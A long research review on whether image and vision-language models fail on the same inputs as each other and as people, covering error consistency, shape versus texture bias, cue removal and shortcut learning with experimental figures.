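### Whether the overlap grew with accuracy

Hacohen and colleagues found that the overlap among networks trained on ImageNet was already high after a few passes through the training data, when accuracy was still low. Mania and colleagues also found overlap among 66 such networks, with a κ of about 0.6 at an average accuracy of 76%. Meding and colleagues' networks had a κ of 0.7 at 69%.

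Mania and colleagues also examined 20 networks that an automated search had designed for CIFAR-10. These averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Independent models with this accuracy would already agree on 93.8%, so κ is again about 0.6 despite the higher raw agreement. The two κ values don't form a proper trend, because the 20 networks were closely related and working on an easier task.

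None of these studies was designed to track κ between models as accuracy rises with the training data held fixed, but their results don't support the idea that image classifiers started with different errors and converged as they improved. Goel and colleagues found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, but these studies show no clear equivalent for image classifiers. Changes in training methods may even have made image classifiers' errors less similar. Many of the strongest recent image models learn from huge web collections, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' results suggest that such models share fewer errors with the older ImageNet networks. They might still share many errors with each other if their web collections are similar.

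### Agreement with people is a separate question

Two models can make similar errors to each other without making errors similar to people's. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, was designed to resemble the primate visual system. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues measured a κ of 0.711 between CORnet-S and the standard ResNet-50, but only 0.066 between CORnet-S and people. AlexNet, with a κ of 0.080, was slightly closer to people than either of those networks.

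Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks and people very likely use different strategies, but the networks' low accuracy again accounts for part of the gap. On line drawings, where people averaged 87% accuracy and the networks 23%, κ could not exceed about 0.08. The same problem affects the one encouraging trend they found, which was that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes. On these images, the weakest network could have reached a κ of at most 0.19 with an average person, compared with 0.59 for the strongest. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, better networks were slightly less consistent with people, though only two people took part.

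Later comparisons used stronger models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite the 2021 Model-vs-Human benchmark as evidence that the gap in error consistency was narrowing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reanalysed the human data from that benchmark and sorted its 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much they reduced human accuracy. Under the most severe distortions, people were guessing and largely stopped agreeing with each other, so a model's failure to match them there means little. Under mild distortion, people still agreed with each other more than with models about which images were hard. When a model and a person were both wrong, though, they often chose the same wrong label, and several models came close to the human level on this measure. Models that combine vision and language matched people most consistently.

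Li and colleagues wanted distortions that even models trained on web images would not have seen. They built six artificial ones, such as replacing each tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best model got 67.5% right, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. κ between models and people was at most about 0.45, similar to the range for older models. Li and colleagues infer that the models became more accurate by using cues that people don't use. This is plausible because some models could still classify pictures at the strongest level of one distortion, where small stickers cover more than 90% of the object, probably by using scraps of background. But each image had only one human response, so the experiment can't show how consistent two people would have been, or how far below that level the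 models were.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does have that baseline. It reused 80 silhouettes from the 2020 comparison, along with the same ten people's responses, and tested 45 models. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. The other 30 answered in text and included models from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families. In 2020, the best network recognised 56% of the silhouettes. In the new test, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, who averaged 72% on these images. Only four of those 34 matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. The remaining 30 more accurate models reached a median of 78% of that level. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency with people was 0.38, and in 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model was less consistent with people.

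The paper treats accuracy and consistency as if they could vary independently, but unequal accuracies limit κ here too. With people at 72%, any model that recognises more than about 89% of the silhouettes must have a κ below 0.489, even if it fails only on the images that people find hardest. Some of the 30 models may have missed the human level for this reason alone. The top four models are more accurate than people and still make human-like errors, with κ between 0.54 and 0.59. With only 80 images, though, the differences among the leading models are uncertain.

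Both this study and LAION-C compared models with people, so their κ values don't directly show how similar the models were to each other. Models that agree very closely with people must also agree with each other, but moderate agreement with people doesn't guarantee this. If the results of two models each have a correlation of r with the share of people who get each image right, the correlation between the two models must be at least 2r² − 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like of the 45 models, r was 0.81, so two models at that level must have an error correlation of at least 0.31. For the encoder SigLIP, which was also more accurate than people, r was only 0.53. That makes the minimum negative, so two models at that level could have uncorrelated errors.

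## Shape, texture and the range of visual cues

Error consistency shows whether two image models fail on the same pictures, but not which cues they use. To find the cues, researchers alter the pictures. They can make two cues point to different answers and record which one a model follows, or remove one cue and measure how much accuracy drops. The first method showed that ImageNet networks of the 2010s mostly followed texture, while people follow shape. Some later models follow shape nearly as often as people do. These models differ from the earlier networks in which cue they follow when shape and texture conflict, but this result doesn't show whether they use fewer cues.

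### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures in four steps:

1. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, this was usually a patch of skin or fur. For a man-made object, it was often a picture crowded with copies of the object.
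3. They replaced any picture that one of their four test networks misclassified, so that every network could recognise both ingredients of every mixture.
4. They combined object and texture pictures by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping its outlines.

This gave 1,280 pictures, of which 80 took their shape and texture from the same category and so contained no conflict. Each of the other 1,200 has two acceptable answers. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among these two kinds:

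shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. People's preference for shape was hard to override. Another group, told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, still gave many shape answers.

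### What the score leaves out

The formula discards every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a model gives 300 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 700 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 300/500, or 60%. A model with 720 shape answers and 480 texture answers also scores 60%, although it recognised one of the two cues in every picture, compared with only 42% of pictures for the first model. If the first model lost half of its texture answers and gained no shape answers, its shape bias would rise to 75%, even though it would recognise fewer cues.

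*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a similar case. It compares a ResNet-50 trained on image labels with one that had first learned to detect how far a photograph was rotated. The rotation network had the higher shape bias, 32% against 22%, but it gave the shape answer for 14.2% of the pictures, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%. The difference came from texture answers, which it gave for 29.8% of the pictures against 48.2%. Its answers matched neither cue for 56% of the pictures, against 38%. The rotation network was also much less accurate on ImageNet (44% against 76%), so its higher shape bias mostly reflected that it recognised less.

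In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise both the pictures and the answer icons used in the original experiment. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image. The textures also contain colour and small shapes. For example, a "bottle texture" made of many bottles contains bottle outlines. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. These objections make the size of the gap between people and networks uncertain, but they matter less when comparing two networks, because both receive the same pictures.

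### How training changes the preference

Local patterns alone are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNet-9, a network that never combines information across a region larger than 9 × 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A network trained on such photographs therefore has little need to use overall shape.

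To remove the useful texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. BagNet-9 scored only 10% on the repainted pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79% and had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the original photographs. Its shape-based rule also transferred better. It put the right class among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs without having trained on them, while the standard network did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones.

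Hermann and colleagues showed that less drastic changes to the training pictures also increase shape bias. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a cat often contains fur but no outline, so texture is the more dependable cue. When they cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, random colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%. In this case the preference did shift from texture to shape. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the pictures and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, while the share that matched neither stayed at about 40%.

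The change lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1% but raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%. Higher shape bias therefore doesn't always come with higher ImageNet accuracy. Yet when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 strong ImageNet networks with identical training settings, the more accurate ones gave more shape answers and had a higher shape bias. The number of texture answers showed no significant relationship with accuracy. The more accurate networks seem to be better at using shape and no worse at using texture.

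A network that classifies mostly by texture still computes a good deal of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of a late layer in each. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. The final steps of the network made little use of the shape information, so low shape bias is poor evidence that a network has no representation of shape.

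### Larger models, image generators and blur

Shape bias rose sharply in some of the largest image models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported 87% for a version of ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most earlier networks had scored 20–30%. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported 99% for Imagen and 93% for Stable Diffusion, two systems that generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with such a system, the experimenter adds noise to the picture and has the system remove the noise once for each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a cat". The caption that gives the best reconstruction is the answer.

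Imagen's errors were also more human-like than those of earlier models, with a κ of 0.31. Its generative objective may explain this. To produce convincing pictures, a model has to learn how whole objects look, while a classifier needs only enough evidence to tell the classes apart.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for most of the effect. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail and with it much of the texture. They shrank the input of an ordinary CLIP-based classifier in the same way, or blurred it by a similar amount, without retraining the classifier. The table gives the results on the Model-vs-Human benchmark. Accuracy and κ, which compares each decider with people, are averages over the benchmark's many kinds of altered pictures.

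| Decider | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP model, full detail | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, shrunken input | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred input | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking the input closed about four-fifths of the gap between the CLIP model's shape bias and Imagen's, and raised the CLIP model's κ above Imagen's. Blurring the input also made most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested behave more like people. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, about the same as the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures. Wolff and colleagues suggest that blur works because people in the benchmark saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is less sensitive to fine detail when viewing time is that short. The amount of blur that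 gave the highest κ roughly matched that loss of detail.

A generative objective can still raise shape bias, though a model doesn't need one to reach Imagen's level. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a series of networks with the same design and data, changing only the balance between predicting the right label and assigning high probability to realistic images. Shape bias rose steadily to nearly 70% as the second goal gained weight. Image size can't explain this rise, because all the networks received the same input.

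The blurred CLIP model had a human level of shape bias with its weights unchanged, so it had learned nothing new about shape. Blur removed information that the model had been using, and its accuracy fell by six percentage points. If we count the blur as part of the decision strategy, the new strategy uses fewer cues than the old one and has a higher shape bias. Among the networks that Hermann and colleagues compared, by contrast, shape bias rose with accuracy while texture answers held steady. A higher shape bias can therefore accompany the use of either fewer or more cues.

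*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that changing the prompt could also steer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, towards shape or texture with little change in accuracy. These models must therefore be able to use both cues. The study found no clear relationship between shape bias and the size of the language model, and GPT-4V, one of the most capable systems at the time, had one of the lowest shape biases measured. The high score of ViT-22B is therefore not part of a general rule that larger models follow shape more often.

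### Shape bias and human-like errors

If people rely on shape, a network that relies more on shape might make more human-like mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* tested this with versions of ResNet-50 trained on different amounts of stylised pictures. On the conflict pictures, κ with people rose from about 0.07 for networks with a shape bias near 21% to 0.098 at 35% and 0.195 at 81%.

The trend is clear, but accuracy explains part of it. Because answers are scored by shape, a network that gives more shape answers is also more accurate, which raises the limit on its κ. The stylised network's κ of 0.195 is above the limit for the standard ResNet-50, so this alone doesn't show that the stylised network's remaining errors were more human-like.

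In other experiments, shape bias and error consistency with people did not always rise together. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer on altered pictures. Shape bias rose in both, but error consistency with people fell for the ResNet and did not change significantly for the transformer. Wolff and colleagues found that shape bias kept rising as they added blur, while κ peaked and then fell. In experiments by Chang Ortega and colleagues, κ with people was highest when the two training goals had similar weight, but shape bias kept rising beyond that point. Two models that both have a shape bias of 90% can therefore fail on different pictures.

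### Recognising a whole object

"Shape" can mean the arrangement of a whole object or just the outline of a part, such as an ear. The cue-conflict test doesn't distinguish the two, since style transfer keeps both. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does. It uses sets of 16 square pieces, made with an image generator, that can be arranged to form either of two animals or objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. Because the two pictures contain identical pieces, a model can tell them apart only by how the pieces are arranged. The model scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

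The 86 models tested varied widely in how many anagram pairs they solved, even at equal accuracy. Two vision transformers of the same size both classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the one trained on ImageNet labels solved 24% of the anagram pairs, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, solved 78%. SigLIP made far more use of the whole arrangement of pieces. BagNets, which process only small regions of an image, solved between 1% and 6%, so the joins between pieces apparently provide little information about the answer.

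Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but hardly improved the anagram score. The stylised networks stopped relying on texture without learning much about whole objects. Across all the models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also better predicted how well models performed on noisy images (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and whether they relied on the object instead of its background (0.76 against 0.32).

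The ability to recognise objects from fragmented outlines appears to grow with the amount of training data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,038 models on everyday objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments, after fitting a simple classifier to each model's internal features. People recognised half of the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained. Most models did much worse, and only those trained on around five billion images came close to people. Training set size correlated with accuracy on the fragments (0.81), while architecture mattered comparatively little. Large models thus seem to gain a cue that small ones mostly lack, though the comparison can't show whether they give up other cues in exchange.

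### Removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict test cannot show how many cues a model is able to use. Suppose two models both answer "cat" for every image of a cat with elephant skin, so both have a shape bias of 100%. The first can use only the outline, while the second uses the outline when it is visible and the fur when it is not. If an experimenter destroys the outline of an ordinary cat but leaves its fur intact, the first model fails and the second still answers "cat".

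Burgert and colleagues ran tests of this second kind, suppressing one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a head or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of models classified the altered pictures. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and models kept.

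| Decider | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Hermann and colleagues also found evidence against a built-in texture bias, since networks trained directly on conflict pictures could learn to name the shape at least as easily as the texture. The ranking of shape above texture is less certain, because the manipulations used to test each cue differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, a filter meant to suppress texture left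 about half of it in place, while 6 × 6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore still lose more from the shuffling.

Comparisons down a column are safer, since the manipulation is the same for every model. Eight of the models in the full comparison had between 93% and 96% accuracy on the original photographs, but they kept between 28% and 76% of that accuracy when local shape was removed. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, and the one with modern training lost less accuracy under all four manipulations. CLIP lost even less and came closest to people overall.

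If a model stays accurate after losing a cue, it must be able to get the right answer from what remains in the picture. The simplest reading of these results is that the newer models can use more cues than the older ones, which is the opposite of narrowing. However, modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out or altered, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar damage. A model might also depend on one kind of cue that survives every manipulation, such as an eye or a wheel small enough to fit inside a single piece.

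Removing two cues at once helps to rule out such cases, because it shows what a model can do with the one that remains. When Burgert and colleagues did this for networks trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. The networks could therefore use texture as well as shape. Repeating this on models of increasing capability would directly test whether more capable models use fewer cues. The test would also need to cover backgrounds and other possible shortcuts, which these four manipulations don't isolate.

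The useful cues also depend on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images and repeated the single-cue tests. Removing colour substantially lowered performance on most of the medical datasets, which include images of stained tissue and photographs of skin. Reducing texture lowered performance most for the satellite networks, probably because fields and housing estates look more like patterns than like objects with an outline. All the networks had the same architecture, so the images and their labels must have determined which cues they learned. If capable models settle on the same cues, they may do so only when trained on the same kind of picture.

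## Shortcuts and whether more capable models drop them

A shortcut works on the training data, so training rewards a network for using it. As models become more capable, they might drop a shortcut, keep it alongside better cues, or replace it with another that the benchmark can't detect. The evidence mostly suggests that they keep it. Larger models trained on more varied data often depend less on a given shortcut, but scale alone has rarely removed one.

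### Why networks learn some cues and not others

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains which cues a network uses by two properties of each cue. Predictiveness is how often the cue indicates the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. A meadow covers more of a photograph than the cow standing in it, so grass may be more available than the cow's outline even if it is less predictive.

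To vary the two properties separately, they made artificial datasets with two classes. Each example has two hidden numbers, z_c for the better cue and z_s for the shortcut. In one set-up, the sign of z_c matches the class 90% of the time and the sign of z_s matches it 85% of the time. The network receives only a list of 100 values that mixes the two:

x = α_c·w_c·z_c + α_s·w_s·z_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions, and α_c and α_s control how strongly each cue appears. Setting α_s to 64 times α_c makes the shortcut much more available but no more predictive.

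The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples, then tested them on 900 combinations of two cues, z_c and z_s, to see which one their answers followed. They define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the optimal classifier gives the shortcut some weight, so the measure counts only the difference. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and the excess was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias. Extra capacity therefore doesn't protect a network from shortcuts and can make it rely on them more.

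Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for which of two cues has more influence on a very wide two-layer network with a common type of nonlinear unit. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ rises with its predictiveness. The rule doesn't predict how much more sensitive the network is to that cue. For cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive cue needs only about 1.24 times the other's amplification to outweigh it.

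Similar effects appeared in more natural images. A ResNet-18 learned to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird itself was 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again. Outside controlled experiments, a feature's predictiveness and availability are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut became more predictive. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that smaller training batches reduced shortcut bias.

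### Networks that ignore a perfect cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that an easy cue can stop a network from learning a better one at all. Each example in their data consists of 50 numbers. One of these separates the two classes with a single threshold, but it is uninformative for 10% of examples, so it allows at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 predicts the class perfectly, but the classes alternate in seven bands along it, so a classifier needs six thresholds to use it.

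The networks scored about 95% on new examples. Shuffling the simple number between examples reduced their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. When the researchers left out the simple number before training, the same networks reached 100%, so they could learn the perfect cues but didn't when an easier, less accurate one was present. An extensive search over training settings didn't change this. Shah and colleagues call this tendency to learn the simplest cue "simplicity bias."

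The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where both halves predicted the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. All four would therefore fail on an image with the wrong digit. They converged on the digit because it was easy to learn, and differences in capability don't explain the convergence.

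Such extreme results may depend on the artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early experiments used partly artificial datasets because separate features are hard to define in natural ones. They prove that simplicity bias exists in networks with one hidden layer. On more realistic images, networks often use several cues at once, including several shortcuts.

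### Removing one shortcut can expose another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, UrbanCars, to study two shortcuts together. Each picture shows a car with a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of training pictures, and both mismatch it in 0.25%.

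A ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training set. The table shows how its accuracy changed when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer, along with results for a method that resamples the training pictures to remove one shortcut. Each figure is the change in percentage points from that network's accuracy on the training mix.

| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
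|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Resampled to remove the background shortcut | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampled to remove the object shortcut | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Removing the background shortcut more than tripled the loss from a wrong object. Li and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut and compare it to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

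*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation in which removing one shortcut exposes a network's reliance on another without necessarily increasing it. In a simplified linear model with independent cues, each cue casts a weighted vote, and a cue that is right with probability p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). If the car's own shape is right 90% of the time, its weight is 2.2, and if the background and object are each right 95% of the time, each has a weight of 2.9. When only the object is wrong, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, which is positive, so the answer is right. Training that removes the background's vote leaves 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the answer becomes wrong even though the object's weight hasn't changed.

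The UrbanCars results fit this account well. If the background no longer affects the model's decision, a picture with only the wrong object should be as hard as one with both shortcuts wrong, and the losses were 36.4 and 35.8 points. When the object shortcut was removed instead, the losses were 60.2 points with only the wrong background and 62.4 with both shortcuts wrong. Alavi also proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts can harm some groups of pictures but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Experiments with deep networks agreed with both predictions.

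The same arithmetic shows how a more capable model could keep its shortcuts but be misled by them less often. If its recognition of car shapes improved until that cue was right 99.9% of the time, the cue's weight would rise to 6.9, more than the 5.9 of both shortcuts combined. The model would then be right whenever it read the car's shape correctly, even if the background and the object both pointed to the wrong answer. The shortcuts would keep their weight, though, and would decide the answer when the car was blurred or half hidden. These weights are optimal for the training data, so even a more capable model would predict such data less well if it set a shortcut's weight to zero, unless the better cue was never wrong.

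### Larger image models and a watermark

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, so networks learned to associate watermarks with cartons. To test this, the researchers added a transparent watermark to every picture in the ImageNet validation set. Carton pictures became easier to classify and most others became harder.

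| Model | Training pictures | Original accuracy | Change with watermark (points) | Change for cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Small vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 2 billion web pictures | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14) | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |

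Larger models with more training data were less affected by the watermark, but all of them still used it. CLIP probably learned the shortcut from its own web data, which also contains watermarked pictures of cartons. Accuracy alone explains little of the improvement. The small vision transformer was no more accurate than ResNet-50 but lost only a third as much accuracy.

Progress on one shortcut also didn't guarantee progress on others. A SWAG model with a retrained last layer coped much better with drawings and other artistic versions of objects than a vision transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet. Yet it lost 10.4 points to misleading backgrounds, nearly twice the vision transformer's 5.4. Fine-tuning the whole SWAG model instead reduced that loss to 4.4 points. The cues a model uses therefore depend partly on how its developers adapt it, even if they start from the same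 large model.

### Early language models and prompt shortcuts

Language models can also pick up shortcuts from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. A model that relies on the added text will get those reviews wrong.

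Larger models usually lost more accuracy. On one set of film reviews, an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters lost 22 points with the trigger sentence, and one with 13 billion lost 34. With the trigger word, they lost 6 and 21 points. On product reviews, however, the largest OPT model lost 35 points with the trigger sentence, while the three smaller ones lost between 49 and 59. The four examples fit both rules equally well, so part of the trend may arise because larger models are better at finding patterns in a prompt.

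At about the same time, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, on 11 of them. As model size increased, accuracy still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models can ignore it and do the one they were given.

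In one of the 11 tasks, models must treat numbers as text and give the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1, a mistake it can make only if it is able to add. PaLM did worse on tasks of this type as it grew, but a single solved example in the prompt stopped the decline. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the competition, gives a similar explanation for prompts whose examples suggest a misleading rule: a capable enough model can work out the real task from the instructions. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model was no better than the smallest. These models are now several generations old, but their results show that shortcut use can rise and then fall with scale, so a trend among small models may not continue in larger ones.

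### Answering without the image

Tests of newer models often remove an input that the task supposedly requires. If a model can answer questions about a picture without seeing it, the text must contain cues to the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). Allowed to reason at length before answering, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and they often described details of the missing images.

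That average overstates how much the text helps, because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark has only yes/no questions, so a model with 70% accuracy with the image could keep 71% of its score by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also published results for three of the models on three benchmarks, which allow a closer comparison. The table gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

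| Model | General academic questions (MMMU-Pro) | Medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM) | Microscopy questions (MicroVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% → 50% | 66% → 49% | 64% → 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 48% | 66% → 44% | 62% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% → 45% | 78% → 38% | 69% → 32% |

Without images, all three models beat the roughly 20% that guessing would give on the medical and microscopy questions, so they found useful cues in the text. But on every benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them. It kept only about half of its accuracy when the images were removed, less than the average in the paper's main result. This suggests that it gained more from the images than its predecessor did. It may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing, which would lower its score even if it could still use the text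 cues.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. When given the images, the models got 67–73% of the remaining academic questions right, so they must have used the images. They got only 15–23% of the remaining microscopy questions right, no better than guessing. The filter lowers these scores, since it also removes easy questions and ones that a model guessed correctly. Even so, there is much less evidence that the models used the microscopy images.

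How much a model loses without the image also depends on the benchmark:

- On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models lost 21 points on average without the images but still scored 51%, against 26% for guessing.
- On *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about groups of people, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.5. People lost only 4.0, so the transcripts probably contained most of the information that the questions required.
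- On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which has no sizeable group of questions that models can answer from text alone, models lost between 34 and 61 points on the basic questions.

*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, lists several reasons why a model may not need the image. For example, the question may already state the important facts, or the model may be able to rule out the wrong options from general knowledge. Some of this is legitimate reasoning and counts as a shortcut only because the benchmark is supposed to measure vision.

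Removing the question instead of the image can reveal cues in the answer options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a paper on a Polish benchmark, cites earlier work in which language models given only the options did considerably better than expected on multiple-choice tests. But in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), accuracy fell sharply without the question text, while some small models did slightly better without the image.

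### Dropped, kept or replaced

Models most clearly drop a shortcut when the training process is changed to target it. On UrbanCars, one method that used labels for both the background and the object eliminated the 69-point drop in accuracy on pictures where both were misleading, but it also reduced accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data from 97.6% to 89.0%. A developer who chose between models by their ordinary test score would therefore reject the one without the shortcuts.

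Most of the results on scale fit better with the idea that models keep their shortcuts as they learn better cues. The largest image models still responded to watermarks, and the late-2025 models could use text cues as well as images. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on arithmetic problems with written-out steps, which skipped steps more often when one of the numbers hinted at the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a study in which performance fell almost to a third of its original level when researchers removed questions that models could answer by recalling a direct factual association.

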